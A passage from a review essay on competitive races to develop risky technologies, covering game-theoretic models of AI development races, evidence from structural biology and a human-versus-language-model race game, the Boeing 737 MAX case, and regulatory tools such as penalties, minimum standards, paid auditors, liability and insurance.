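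Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the effects with four historical cases. They use the American missile build-up of the 1950s as an example of the gamble a laggard may take when it cannot see its rival's position. The space race shows what can happen when a close rival's progress becomes public. The United States had not been treating its satellite programme as urgent, but it put up a satellite four months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957. South Africa had secretly built six nuclear weapons by 1990 without provoking its rivals into a race. Most members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty know they are far behind the nuclear powers and do not try to catch up.

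There is only one case for each combination of a large or small gap and public or private information, so the cases illustrate the argument rather than test it. The South African case also fits badly. Emery-Xu and colleagues class it as a small gap with a capable leader, but South Africa was far behind both superpowers. Experiments are a better way to find out whether people who fall behind take more risks.

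These results support a regulator publishing developers' capabilities either early in a technology's development, when luck still matters a great deal, or when one developer is far ahead. If two developers are level and close to the goal, a public ranking may make both hurry, so the regulator could collect the same information in confidence instead. Secrecy has another drawback that neither paper includes. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make mutual restraint harder to sustain.

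### Who competes with whom

In Han and colleagues' model, any developer can meet any other. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) places the same race on networks of 100 to 1,024 developers, where each developer races only against those it is linked to and may copy their behaviour. It compares regular grids, in which everyone has the same number of neighbours, with uneven networks, in which most developers have a few links and a small number of hubs have many.

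The grids made almost no difference. A little safe behaviour appeared near the upper end of the dilemma zone, but the need for regulation stayed much the same. In the uneven networks, unsafe behaviour fell markedly in almost all conditions, in both short and long races. It fell further when a developer's neighbours were also linked to each other.

For example, suppose a hub races against 20 neighbours in the short race, with a setback risk of 0.6 and a speed gain of 1.5, and developers compare their total earnings. An unsafe hub with safe neighbours earns 60 per race, or 1,200 in total. Its success leads the neighbours to copy it, and it then earns only 30 per race, or 600 in total. A safe hub whose neighbours copy it earns 50 per race, so its total stays at 1,000. Safe hubs therefore do better in the long run, and other hubs linked to them start to copy them.

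Cimpeanu and colleagues conclude that a regulator could influence a whole industry by acting on a few well-connected participants. That would be much cheaper than inspecting hundreds of developers.

The conclusion is hard to apply to a few large firms. If five companies all compete for the same customers, each has four rivals, so none is a hub. Their network is a small version of the fully connected group in which Cimpeanu and colleagues found no improvement.

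An uneven network of five firms may not help either, because the result relies on firms imitating those that earn more. Suppose one large company competes with four small ones, each in a separate market. When all five are safe, the large company earns 200 and each small one earns 50. If a small company becomes unsafe, its earnings rise to 60 and the large company's drop to 150. In the model, the small company may still copy the large one, because 150 is more than 60, and return to earning 50. A company that worked out its own interest would stay unsafe and keep earning 60. Large firms with lawyers, analysts and detailed knowledge of their markets are more likely to make this calculation than to copy whoever earns the most. Acting on influential participants is therefore more promising in a field with hundreds of laboratories, where smaller ones often adopt the practices of leading institutes,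 than in a race between a few companies.

Firms can also be connected by using similar technology. Choi and colleagues find that firms are more likely to release products prematurely when their technologies are closely related. One plausible reason is that a firm whose product turns out to be safe will expect its rival's to be safe too, so it has more to gain from releasing first.

### What to look for

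The directions in the table come from models, and nobody has tested them against a large set of real races. Where the models disagree, the regulator has to judge which model's assumptions better fit the race it wants to regulate.

| Feature | What a regulator can check | Predicted effect on danger | How far the models agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| More racers | How many developers are close enough to win | Usually higher | Armstrong and colleagues, Gan and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues mostly agree; in Polborn's model two racers are usually the worst case |
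| Small leads settle the outcome | Patents, customer lock-in, how clear the remaining steps are | Higher | Broad agreement |
| Greater enmity | What each side expects to lose if the other wins | Higher | Armstrong and colleagues and Emery-Xu and colleagues agree |
| Rivals know each other's capabilities | Published test results, public demonstrations | Lower if luck matters, higher if the race is highly decisive and close | Partial; the answer depends on luck, enmity and differences in capability |
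| Losers can also cause a disaster | Whether developers run dangerous tests before anyone has won | Higher | Emery-Xu and colleagues find this in all their versions |
| A few hubs that many others copy | Who competes with whom, whose practices spread | Lower | Only Cimpeanu and colleagues; doubtful for a few large firms |

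## Do people who race really cut corners?

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and compete to publish each one first. Their results go into a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, with quality scores, so there is an unusually good record of how racing affects their work. Hill and Stein (2025) used this archive in *Race to the Bottom* to compare the projects most exposed to competition with those least exposed.

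To find a protein's structure, a biologist usually grows a crystal of the protein, fires X-rays at it and fits a model of the atoms to the resulting pattern. Three scores measure how well the scientists did this work, regardless of how important the protein is. Resolution is the finest detail that the data can show, measured in ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), so a lower number is better. R-free measures how badly the model fits data that the biologist set aside while building it. The third score counts the parts of the protein chain that the model bends at unlikely angles.

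Hill and Stein could not observe how much competition each team feared, so they started with each project's potential, meaning how often other scientists would probably cite it. They predicted this from facts known before the work began, such as the protein's type, the species it came from and the number of earlier papers about it. Their main comparison covers about 16,000 proteins whose structures were first solved by university or company laboratories.

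Projects at the 90th percentile of potential were about 60 percent more likely to be in a priority race than those at the 10th percentile (roughly 10 percent versus 6 percent). In a priority race, two teams independently deposited the same structure before either had released it. The high-potential projects also took about two and a half months less from data collection to deposit, and their quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. If quality follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move a project from the median to about the 24th percentile.

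Allowing for protein size reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth, so the gap doesn't seem to arise mainly because important proteins are larger and therefore harder to work on. Nor does it seem to arise only because careless scientists choose important projects, since a gap of about 0.5 standard deviations remained when Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist. In that comparison, however, the difference in speed was no longer statistically significant.

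### Scientists with less reason to hurry

A better test is to look at scientists who care less about coming first. Since the early 2000s, the US government and other funders have paid "structural genomics" groups to solve the structures of a wide variety of proteins and share the results. These groups publish about a fifth of their structures in journals, compared with more than four fifths for other laboratories. If quality fell with potential only because important proteins are harder to solve, it should fall as steeply in these groups as it does elsewhere.

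Between the 10th and 90th percentiles of potential, quality dropped by about 0.26 standard deviations in the structural genomics groups and 0.65 in other laboratories. Hill and Stein attribute the difference, about 0.4, to competition. They consider this a cautious estimate because the structural genomics groups may also compete a little. On the least important proteins, both kinds of laboratory did equally good work.

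However, structural genomics groups also list more scientists per structure than the other laboratories and work on smaller proteins. If their larger teams handle difficult proteins better, the comparison exaggerates the effect of competition. They also deposit their structures about a year sooner on average because they often don't write a paper, so the time between data collection and deposit is only a rough measure of haste.

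Structures that ended up in a priority race were only 0.02 standard deviations worse than the rest, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. This result is harder to reconcile with the claim that racing lowers quality. Hill and Stein reply that scientists hurry because they fear a rival, whether or not one exists, and the archive shows only the rivals who actually appeared. So they compared human proteins with those of other species. Human proteins are more useful in medicine and 3.3 percentage points more likely to be in a race. Biologists finished their structures about two months faster, with quality about 0.2 standard deviations lower. This supports the argument only if human proteins do not differ in some other way that affects quality.

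Hill and Stein also ran an experiment. They asked structural biologists to imagine a project and told them, at random, that the chance of another team working on it was either below 10 percent or above 90 percent. The 309 who replied expected to spend 17 months on the project when competition was unlikely and 11 months when it was likely. But an index of their answers about six quality checks, such as repeating key experiments, fell by only 3.4 percent.

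So most of the time saved did not come from dropping these checks. The scientists may have planned to work longer hours, put other projects aside or do a less ambitious study. They may also have been reluctant to admit to careless work, even anonymously. In a larger survey across several fields, from ecology to optics, 8,237 of nearly 100,000 scientists replied. Competition shortened the expected time in every field and reduced checks in almost all of them. Random assignment makes it clear that competition caused these differences, but the scientists were only saying what they would do, with nothing at stake.

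### What the haste cost

Chemists need a protein structure with a resolution of about 2.5 ångströms or better to design a drug that fits the protein, and about 35 percent of the structures from ordinary laboratories are less precise than that. Some other uses of a structure do not need much precision.

A later team can improve a poor structure, but usually has to start again with a new crystal. In Hill and Stein's example, a biologist could reach a resolution of 2.5 ångströms in a year or rush to a coarser 3 ångströms in six months. If she rushes, someone else needs another year to reach 2.5, so the same result takes 18 months of work instead of 12. A naturalist who publishes a survey of 350 bird species instead of 700 doesn't waste work this way, because the next naturalist can add the missing birds without repeating the rest.

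Later work recovered about 75 percent of the quality lost to racing. The first improvement took 3.1 years on average, and the best version appeared after 4.1 years. Hill and Stein estimate the cost of this repeated work by multiplying the number of repeated structures by the cost of solving one, about $120,000. Depending on which repeats they count, the total since 1971 is between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion. If a structure costs anywhere from $80,000 to $160,000, the range widens to between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion.

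The upper figure is too high as an estimate of repairs, because it counts every repeated structure, including those no better than the original. The lower one counts only full improvements, but some scientists would have returned to old structures with better equipment even without a race. Hill and Stein also acknowledge that a second team may save money by starting from the first team's structure. But the estimate leaves out the harm from waiting years for a usable structure, as well as the benefit of having a rough one sooner. It therefore gives an idea of how much racing wastes, but does not show that science would be better off without racing.

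### Losing costs less than scientists think

Models of racing often assume that the loser gets nothing. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) measured what losers get in structural biology. It found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which a second team was "scooped", meaning it had already deposited its work when the first team's structure came out.

Scooped teams were only 2.6 percent less likely to publish. They were 20 percent less likely to publish in one of the top ten journals, and their papers received 21 percent fewer citations. At that rate, if the winner's paper gets 100 citations, the loser's gets 79, or 44 percent of the total. Most of the citation gap came from publishing in less prominent journals.

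| After being scooped | What scientists expected | What the records show |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of publishing | 66% | 85% |
| Citations compared with the winner | 59% fewer | 21% fewer |
| Loser's share of all citations | 29% | 44% |

The expectations come from a survey of 915 structural biologists, who also put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 25 percent, while the records suggest about 3 percent. The gap is a measured example of the problem sceptics of race talk describe, in which people hurry because they misjudge their situation. Publishing the true figures might calm such a race a little, and some journals have gone further by offering to consider papers from scooped teams.

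The scientists' fears had some basis, though. Being scooped hurt novices more, with their later work receiving 32 percent fewer citations, compared with 13 percent fewer for their experienced co-authors. The main figures also cover only teams that had finished their work before they were scooped. Teams scooped after collecting their data but before depositing a structure took 1.3 years longer to deposit, often because they widened or redirected their projects. Teams that gave up without depositing anything do not appear in the archive.

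### Putting people in a race

Field data cannot show what a scientist would have done in the same project under different conditions. In an experiment reported in July 2026, Fernández Domingos and Han tried to control those conditions by having people play an online version of Han and colleagues' race. Each player acted as a company competing against one other company. In every round, both chose between a safe step and an unsafe one, which took them 1.5 times as far and earned more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them.

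As in the original model, a player's risk of a setback rose in proportion to their unsafe choices, here up to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which took away everything they had earned.

Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two main predictions, announcing them in advance. They expected people to be safer with a maximum risk of 90 percent than with 60 percent, and they expected a separate test of people's taste for gambling to predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Unsafe choices were about equally common at 60 and 90 percent. The researchers added the 10 percent version after the first results came in. Its players seem to have been unsafe somewhat more often, although the paper is inconsistent about the direction of this difference.

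The rules of the game may explain why players responded only weakly to risk. The table shows a player's expected points in a race of nine rounds, the average length.

| | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both players always safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both players always unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Unsafe once, against a rival who is always safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |

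Even at the highest maximum risk, 90 percent, a player could gain a lot from cutting corners occasionally. Constant unsafe play is disastrous at that level, but a single unsafe choice in nine rounds carries a risk of only 10 percent and wins the whole prize, because any lead at the end is enough.

After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. They chose what to look for after seeing the data, which makes these exploratory results more likely to be due to chance. The table gives the coefficients from their fullest analysis and what each implies for the odds of an unsafe choice (the probability of an unsafe choice divided by the probability of a safe one).

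| What happened before the choice | Coefficient | Odds of an unsafe choice |
|---|---|---|
| The rival was unsafe in the previous round | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | 83% higher |
| The player is one step further ahead, after both were safe | −0.296 (p = 0.048) | 26% lower |
| The player is one step further ahead, after it alone was unsafe | −0.296 + 0.466 = 0.170 | 19% higher |
| The player was unsafe in the first round | 0.217 (p below 0.1) | 24% higher |

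The p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as significant. The clearest pattern is that people copied a rival's unsafe choice. If a player would otherwise be unsafe half the time, an unsafe move by the rival raises this to about 65 percent. Copying makes sense under these rules because a player who stays safe after a rival has moved half a step ahead will lose the whole prize unless the rival slips back.

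Even this pattern is uncertain. In the type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, which allows some pairs to be more unsafe than others throughout, the coefficient for copying drops to 0.282 and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). Two players may act alike partly because of something other than copying in the history of their race.

The evidence that players who fall behind play less safely is weaker still, although the paper takes its title from this finding. The effect is barely significant in the fullest analysis, and not significant (p = 0.113) if the first-round choice is left out. It also applies only to players who have just been safe. Among those who have just been unsafe, being ahead goes with slightly *more* unsafe play. The idea is still plausible, because earlier experiments on contests, which Fernández Domingos and Han cite, found that people often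 take more risks when they have little chance of winning.

Every player also had a rival, so the experiment can show how people respond to each other while competing, but not whether competition makes them act less safely. Testing that would require a comparison group of people developing alone.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play the same game in August 2026. Fernández Domingos and Han were among the co-authors, so the team could compare the models directly with the human players. The team collected 60 records of play from each of seven OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models.

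| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano came close to the human average, but that does not mean it played like a person. People varied much more than most models did. Pham and colleagues used a computer program to group games with similar patterns of play. People's games appeared in all eleven groups it found, while almost all the games of Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 fell into two. Opus 5 was unsafe almost every time at the lowest risk and almost never at the highest, whereas people ranged from very safe to very unsafe at every risk level.

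Instructions could also outweigh every other factor in the game. Pham and colleagues told some models to act as an executive with a particular attitude to risk. Changing the attitude from the most cautious to the most daring raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, measured taste for gambling was almost unrelated to unsafe play. The two measures are not equivalent, because the models were told which attitude to adopt, while people brought their own to the game.

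It is also unclear whether language models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested this on a different, smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but updated the state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent. When the researchers gave it the immediate consequences of each choice, its unsafe choices rose from 52 to 61 percent, even though the rules had not changed. The seven models in the main comparison may understand the game better, but their choices alone do not show this.

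Language models are therefore poor substitutes for people in experiments on racing. Pham and colleagues' results also do not show how AI companies behave, because executives and engineers make those decisions under pressures that the game leaves out. The experiment would be more relevant if companies let AI systems choose how fast to work. Even then, a regulator would have to test the specific system and instructions in use, since the models in this experiment raced differently from one another.

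### The Boeing 737 MAX

In 2010 the European manufacturer Airbus announced the A320neo, an airliner with more efficient engines. Its American rival Boeing responded in 2011 by putting new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, instead of building a new aircraft. The new engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software that could push its nose down. The software relied on a single sensor at a time, and false readings triggered it on two flights that crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

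After an 18-month investigation, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which has a section on competitive pressure. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), the report links competition with the A320neo to pressure on Boeing to cut costs. WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures* reports that the company rushed the plane's development. Rick Larsen, who chaired the aviation subcommittee, said that managers had put countdown clocks in conference rooms.

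These findings show how pressure from a rival can reach the people who design a product, but not how much of the disaster it caused. The committee also blamed faulty technical assumptions, concealment by Boeing and the company's influence over the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the agency that approved the plane. It wrote that the crashes were "not the result of a singular failure", according to *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says* (Levin, 2020). Airbus competed in the same market without a comparable disaster.

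The contest was also only partly a race, because Airbus had moved first and neither company could expect to win every customer. Boeing needed its plane to be cheap to buy and run as well as ready soon. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed training in a flight simulator. This gave Boeing a reason to keep changes to the plane from triggering that requirement, however long development took. Ordinary price competition can also tempt companies to cut corners.

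The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, which matters when judging how it assigns blame. Boeing's public reply did not settle what role competition played. According to Xinhua's *Boeing responds to House committee report on 737 MAX* (2020), the company said it had adopted many recommendations and the results of its own reviews. A single inquiry after a disaster also cannot show how often companies face similar pressure and still produce a safe plane.

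### When the regulator is in a hurry

Regulators can work under time pressure too. In 1992 the United States began charging drug companies fees to pay for faster reviews by the Food and Drug Administration, which in return accepted deadlines for its decisions. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that approvals bunched just before the deadlines. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had about 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times. Because withdrawals are rare, the estimate was very uncertain, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 27.8.

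The agency's staff replied that the data contained errors and that the difference was no longer significant once they had corrected them. Carpenter and his co-authors made corrections but maintained that deadlines were linked to safety problems, and in 2012 Carpenter and other co-authors reported a similar link. Even a reliable link would not prove that haste caused the problems. Reviewers may decide easy cases early and spend all the available time on drugs they have doubts about. Those drugs would then be riskier and more likely to win approval near the deadline.

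This case concerns pressure on a regulator, not a race between developers. It still matters for regulating races, because a safety check offers less protection if the people doing it must finish by a fixed date, whatever they have found.

### Why poor research says little about catastrophe

The evidence that competition can lower quality is fairly strong for structural biology, where records of real careers and a randomised survey both support this. It is much weaker for catastrophic risk. A poor protein structure stays in the archive until someone improves it, and later teams did recover most of the lost quality, but no one could redo the work after a disaster that killed the people needed to do it.

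The incentives differ as well. A biologist who publishes a rough structure first still gets most of the credit, and others have to improve it. Developers who might die in a catastrophe or lose their whole business have a stronger reason to be careful. In the two-firm game described earlier, a large enough danger made safe development the better choice. Evidence from a field where people suffer little from their own mistakes cannot show how much such a danger restrains developers.

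Average quality is also a poor guide to rare failures. Suppose that quality follows a bell curve and competition lowers it by 0.4 standard deviations, Hill and Stein's cautious estimate. If a project fails whenever its quality is more than two standard deviations below the original average, failures rise from 2.3 to 5.5 percent of projects. If the cutoff is four standard deviations below that average, failures rise from about 3 to 16 in 100,000, a fivefold increase. A modest loss of average quality could therefore make rare disasters much more common. But if disasters come from a danger that the quality scores do not measure, the same loss might make no difference.

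Better evidence would come from records of near misses, such as leaks from laboratories that handle deadly viruses or failed safety tests at AI companies. Researchers could compare how often near misses happen when rivals are close and when rivals are far behind. They would also need to know how much dangerous work each organisation does and whether it reports its failures honestly, since a company in a close race has more reason to hide them.

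## Which rules make racers safer, and which backfire?

In a race to develop a risky technology, a regulator can punish unsafe work, reward safe work, set a minimum level of safety, audit developers, make them pay for the damage they cause, or limit how fast they work. Some of these rules work only under narrow conditions, and a badly placed one can leave the technology less safe than no rule would.

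### Penalties and rewards

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds penalties and rewards to the short race described earlier, in which developers compete for a prize of 10,000 over 100 steps and unsafe developers move 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. The developers impose these incentives on each other. A punisher always works safely and slows down any rival that was unsafe in the previous round, for example by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. A rewarder also works safely and helps safe rivals move faster, perhaps by lending them staff. Both give up some of their own speed to do this.

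Suppose a punisher gives up 0.2 of its speed to take 0.8 from an unsafe rival. After the first round, the punisher moves at 0.8 and the rival at 0.7, so the punisher wins. It needs about 125 rounds to finish, which makes the prize worth 80 per round. Two unsafe developers racing each other would each earn only 30 per round at a setback risk of 0.6. Punishing spreads because it earns more, and once everyone is safe, each developer earns 50 per round instead of 30.

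At a setback risk of 0.2, the same penalty does harm. Two unsafe developers would earn 60 each, but a punisher still earns 80 against an unsafe rival, so punishers take over again and each developer ends up with only 50. A penalty that does little harm to the punisher and a lot to its target spreads safe behaviour whether or not the danger justifies it.

Penalties can work even when they are expensive. If slowing a rival by 1 costs the punisher 1, the punisher stops moving altogether and the rival crawls along at 0.5. The rival still wins, but it needs 198 rounds instead of 67, so the prize is worth about 51 per round to it instead of 150, before allowing for the risk of a setback. Leaving out small amounts, the punishing strategy prevails over the unsafe one when

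p_r > 1 − 1/(s + 2W/r),

where r is the number of rounds the slowed developer needs. Without a penalty, r is W/s and the formula gives the original threshold of 0.78. With r at 198, the threshold is 0.60. If a penalty stops both developers for good, it falls to 0.33 and covers the whole dilemma zone. In ordinary social dilemmas, Han and colleagues note, punishment promotes cooperation only if it hurts the target much more than the punisher. In a race, a wasteful penalty can still work because it keeps the offender from the prize.

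However, punishers can disappear by chance, because when everyone is safe they earn the same as safe developers that never punish. Unsafe developers can then return and exploit those who are left. A public regulator avoids this problem because it isn't trying to win the race itself.

Rewards are less stable. Suppose a rewarder gives up 1.5 units of speed to add 3 to a safe rival's speed. Two rewarders each move at 2.5, and rewarding prevails over unsafe development at any risk above 0.44. But a safe developer that accepts help without giving any moves at 4, while its helper makes no progress. Such free riders soon replace the rewarders, and unsafe developers can then replace the free riders. Rewarders are rare at any given time, though they help safe behaviour return.

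This weakness also explains why rewards did not suppress useful risk-taking in the innovation zone. Free riders displaced rewarders, and unsafe developers then displaced the free riders. In the dilemma zone, penalties reduced unsafe behaviour at least as much as rewards did, except when giving help slowed the helper substantially but sped up the recipient far more. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when the risk is unknown and penalties when regulators know early that it is high, as with new aircraft and medical products.

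Counting harm to outsiders would justify penalties at lower levels of risk than in the model. The model also assumes that a safe developer can speed up without causing harm. In Gan's model, however, faster capability research generally adds danger, so help that speeds up a careful company could make things worse.

### Minimum standards

A minimum standard sets how safe a product must be, but several companies may share the work of making it safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a general developer that builds an AI system and a specialist that adapts it, for example for use in hospitals. The regulator first announces a minimum level of safety for one or both companies. The companies then agree how to divide the revenue. After that, the general developer decides how safe to make its system, and then the specialist decides how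 much safety to add.

In the simplest example, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without a rule, two companies that split the revenue equally each add 0.25 units of safety, because adding more would cost a company more than its half of the extra revenue. The table uses the model's equations to show what happens under two rules.

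| Rule | General developer adds | Final safety | General developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| General developer must reach 0.5, specialist must reach 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The standard of 0.49 reduces safety even though the product was already safer than that. It guarantees that the specialist will bring any system up to 0.49, so the general developer can stop investing in safety. The specialist then does all the safety work and keeps almost no profit, but it still prefers that to leaving the market. With an equal split, any standard between 0.375 and 0.5 has this effect, and a standard of 0.38 would lower the final level of safety by almost a quarter.

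Laufer and colleagues prove that in this simple version, there is always some weak standard on the specialist alone that lowers safety, as long as both companies receive part of the revenue. A stricter standard avoids this. At 0.6, for instance, the final product is safer than with no standard, but the general developer adds only about 0.05 and the specialist earns nothing.

With suitable standards on both companies, safety doubles in the example and each company's profit rises by a third. The companies could not reach this result through promises alone. If the general developer added 0.5 and trusted the specialist to do the same, the specialist could earn 0.31 instead of 0.25 by stopping at a final safety level of 0.75, while the general developer would earn only 0.125. The general developer expects this, so it adds less from the start. A binding rule removes that risk, so these companies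 too have a selfish reason to ask for one.

The backfiring effect also appeared in simulations where the companies chose both safety and performance. It occurred when the standard was just below the unregulated level of safety and applied mostly to the specialist. But the model leaves out competition between general developers and assumes that companies always obey the standard. It also assumes that customers pay for every improvement in safety, though they may not pay for improvements they cannot see. In another model of an AI provider and its business customers, discussed earlier, a minimum standard never reduced investment in safety. Regulators should therefore check whether a rule could backfire, especially when it applies only to the last company in a chain.

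### Paying auditors to stay careful

Penalties and standards depend on someone noticing unsafe work. Under a proposal called regulatory markets, governments set safety targets and require companies to hire licensed private auditors, who compete to find better ways of checking safety. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) extends the same race model to examine how a government should pay these auditors.

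A good auditor spends 1 more on staff and tools than a poor one and detects an unsafe company 60 percent of the time, while a poor one detects nothing. A company that is caught must slow to half the speed of a safe developer. Companies know how good their auditor is before deciding how to behave, so some may be safe only when they have a good one.

The government could pay auditors a bounty for each unsafe company they catch, or it could pay every auditor and take the money back from any it finds missed unsafe work. Bova and colleagues call the second arrangement a vigilant incentive. The table gives an auditor's net income when the payment is 1.2.

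| How companies behave | Bounty, good auditor | Bounty, poor auditor | Vigilant incentive, good auditor | Vigilant incentive, poor auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the auditor is good | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

A bounty of 1.2 does not cover a good auditor's costs even if every company is unsafe. A bounty of 3 would cover them at first, bringing in 1.8 on average. But companies would learn to be safe in front of good auditors, who would then have no violations to catch. The auditors would stop investing, and unsafe work would return. Bounties also give auditors a reason to exaggerate or invent violations.

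With the vigilant incentive, auditors earn more by being good than by being poor, as long as companies would become unsafe under a poor auditor. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of being good, which is 1 in this example. The payment has to be higher if poor auditors sometimes catch unsafe companies by luck. If they catch 50 percent of them, for instance, the minimum would be 1.33.

Even then, auditors become complacent once companies are safe out of habit, because a poor auditor then earns 1.2 and a good one only 0.2. After a while, some company discovers that it can cut corners again. Raising the payment makes complacency less common, but it also keeps auditors working hard where the danger is too small to justify it. Above a payment of about 2.8, a good auditor would profit even if no company became safer.

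More detection is not always better in this model either. When companies are slowed to half speed, a detection rate of around 60 percent comes closest to producing safe behaviour at just those risk levels where developers benefit from it. At a lower rate, companies still behave unsafely in part of the dilemma zone, and a much higher rate deters them from taking useful risks.

Bova and colleagues also compare private auditors with a government agency that has the same detection rate and never relaxes. The agency eliminates unsafe behaviour throughout the dilemma zone, but it over-regulates much more in the innovation zone. Private auditors tend to give up where they cannot change companies' behaviour, which limits the damage from misplaced rules. This advantage shrinks if the public also stands to lose, because over-regulation is then less harmful relative to an accident.

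The hardest condition to meet is that the government must discover what auditors miss, so it needs its own inspectors who understand the newest systems. If it learns of a failure only from an accident, it can take back the auditor's payment but cannot undo the harm, which may be acceptable for faulty products but not for a catastrophe.

### Making developers pay for damage

In principle, liability can work without inspectors, because a company that must compensate everyone it harms has a reason to find and remove dangers that no regulator knows about. Under strict liability, the company pays even if it was careful, while under negligence law it pays only if it took less care than a court considers reasonable.

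Suppose a safety measure costs $20 million and reduces the chance of an accident from 2 to 1 percent. The accident would cause $5 billion of damage, so the measure prevents an expected loss of $50 million. Under strict liability, a company with $10 billion in assets would pay for the measure. A company with $1 billion in assets, which economists would call judgment-proof, could lose only that amount, so the measure would reduce its expected loss by just $10 million and it would refuse to pay.

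No company is rich enough to escape this problem entirely. If the accident caused $500 billion of damage, the larger company would still lose at most $10 billion, so it would reject any measure costing more than $100 million, even though that measure would be worth $5 billion to the public.

Damages may also fail to deter a racer that would need the prize to pay them. In the two-firm game described earlier, an unsafe firm's expected payoff was 72 against a safe rival and 40.5 against an unsafe one. If it had to pay damages of 250 whenever its own work caused a disaster, those payoffs would fall to 47 and 15.5, and it would do better to be safe. But the disaster in that game also destroys the prize, so a firm with no other assets could not pay, and the threat of damages would not change its choice.

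Compulsory insurance can solve part of the problem by making the firm pay before the disaster. With a 10 percent risk, cover for 250 costs an unsafe firm at least 25 in advance, which has the same effect as the damages. In the accident example, an insurer covering the full $5 billion would have to charge at least $100 million to a company without the safety measure and $50 million to one with it. Even the smaller company would now save money by adopting the measure. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) explains that insurance has to be compulsory because a company gains nothing by insuring against losses it would never pay.

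The benefit of insurance disappears if the insurer cannot tell a careful company from a careless one. Both then pay the same premium and the insurer bears the losses, so neither company has much reason to be careful. This is called moral hazard. Insurers can reduce it by inspecting companies, charging careless ones more and leaving each company to bear part of its own losses. But insurers also compete with each other, and to win customers, some have set premiums too low or helped customers hide information.

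The best evidence Trout cites comes from environmental liability. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) and Boomhower (2019) both found signs that companies took less care when they could escape large claims through bankruptcy, and Boomhower found that compulsory insurance can help. In theory, though, a company likely to go bankrupt may spend freely on safety, because the money would otherwise go to its victims, but this effect is weak for rare disasters.

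Trout proposes requiring AI companies to insure against catastrophic risks with a specialised insurer, preferably one owned jointly by the companies it insures. A company could not meet the requirement by setting up its own insurer. Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the research.

No insurer can cover every loss, however. A $5 billion policy makes a developer account for only $5 billion of damage, even if an accident could cause a hundred times as much. If a disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to make a claim, so an ordinary premium would not reflect that risk.

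Liability can be too weak even when the developer could pay damages. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) gives the example of companies that sell legal advice produced by AI. These companies often limit their liability by contract, and customers who used the service because they couldn't afford a lawyer may be unable to afford one to sue. The paper also warns that uncertain liability can make companies too cautious with a new technology.

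Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, accepts a role for liability in ordinary accidents but questions whether it should govern the development of the most advanced AI. He is concerned about proposals such as California's SB 1047, a failed bill that would have made developers liable for harm caused by customers who misuse their models. Under such laws, judges and juries would decide how careful a developer had to be, usually after the harm had occurred, so a racing company would have little guidance beforehand.

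### Safety work and speed

Developers can still race under a rule that requires more safety work. Gan calculates how much this matters by making every AI company in his model devote more of its computing power to safety.

| Computing power spent on safety | Racing companies spend on capability research | Chance of catastrophe in a race | Chance of catastrophe at the coordinated speed |
|---|---|---|---|
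| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 59% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

These are scenario numbers, not estimates of the real danger. The last column assumes the common rule described earlier.

If the companies kept spending half of their computing power on capability research, a 25 percent safety share would reduce the risk to about 46 percent by the model's formulas. But the rule makes them speed up, as they did when safety research became more productive, so the risk falls only to 53.6 percent and they finish in about 16 months instead of 18.

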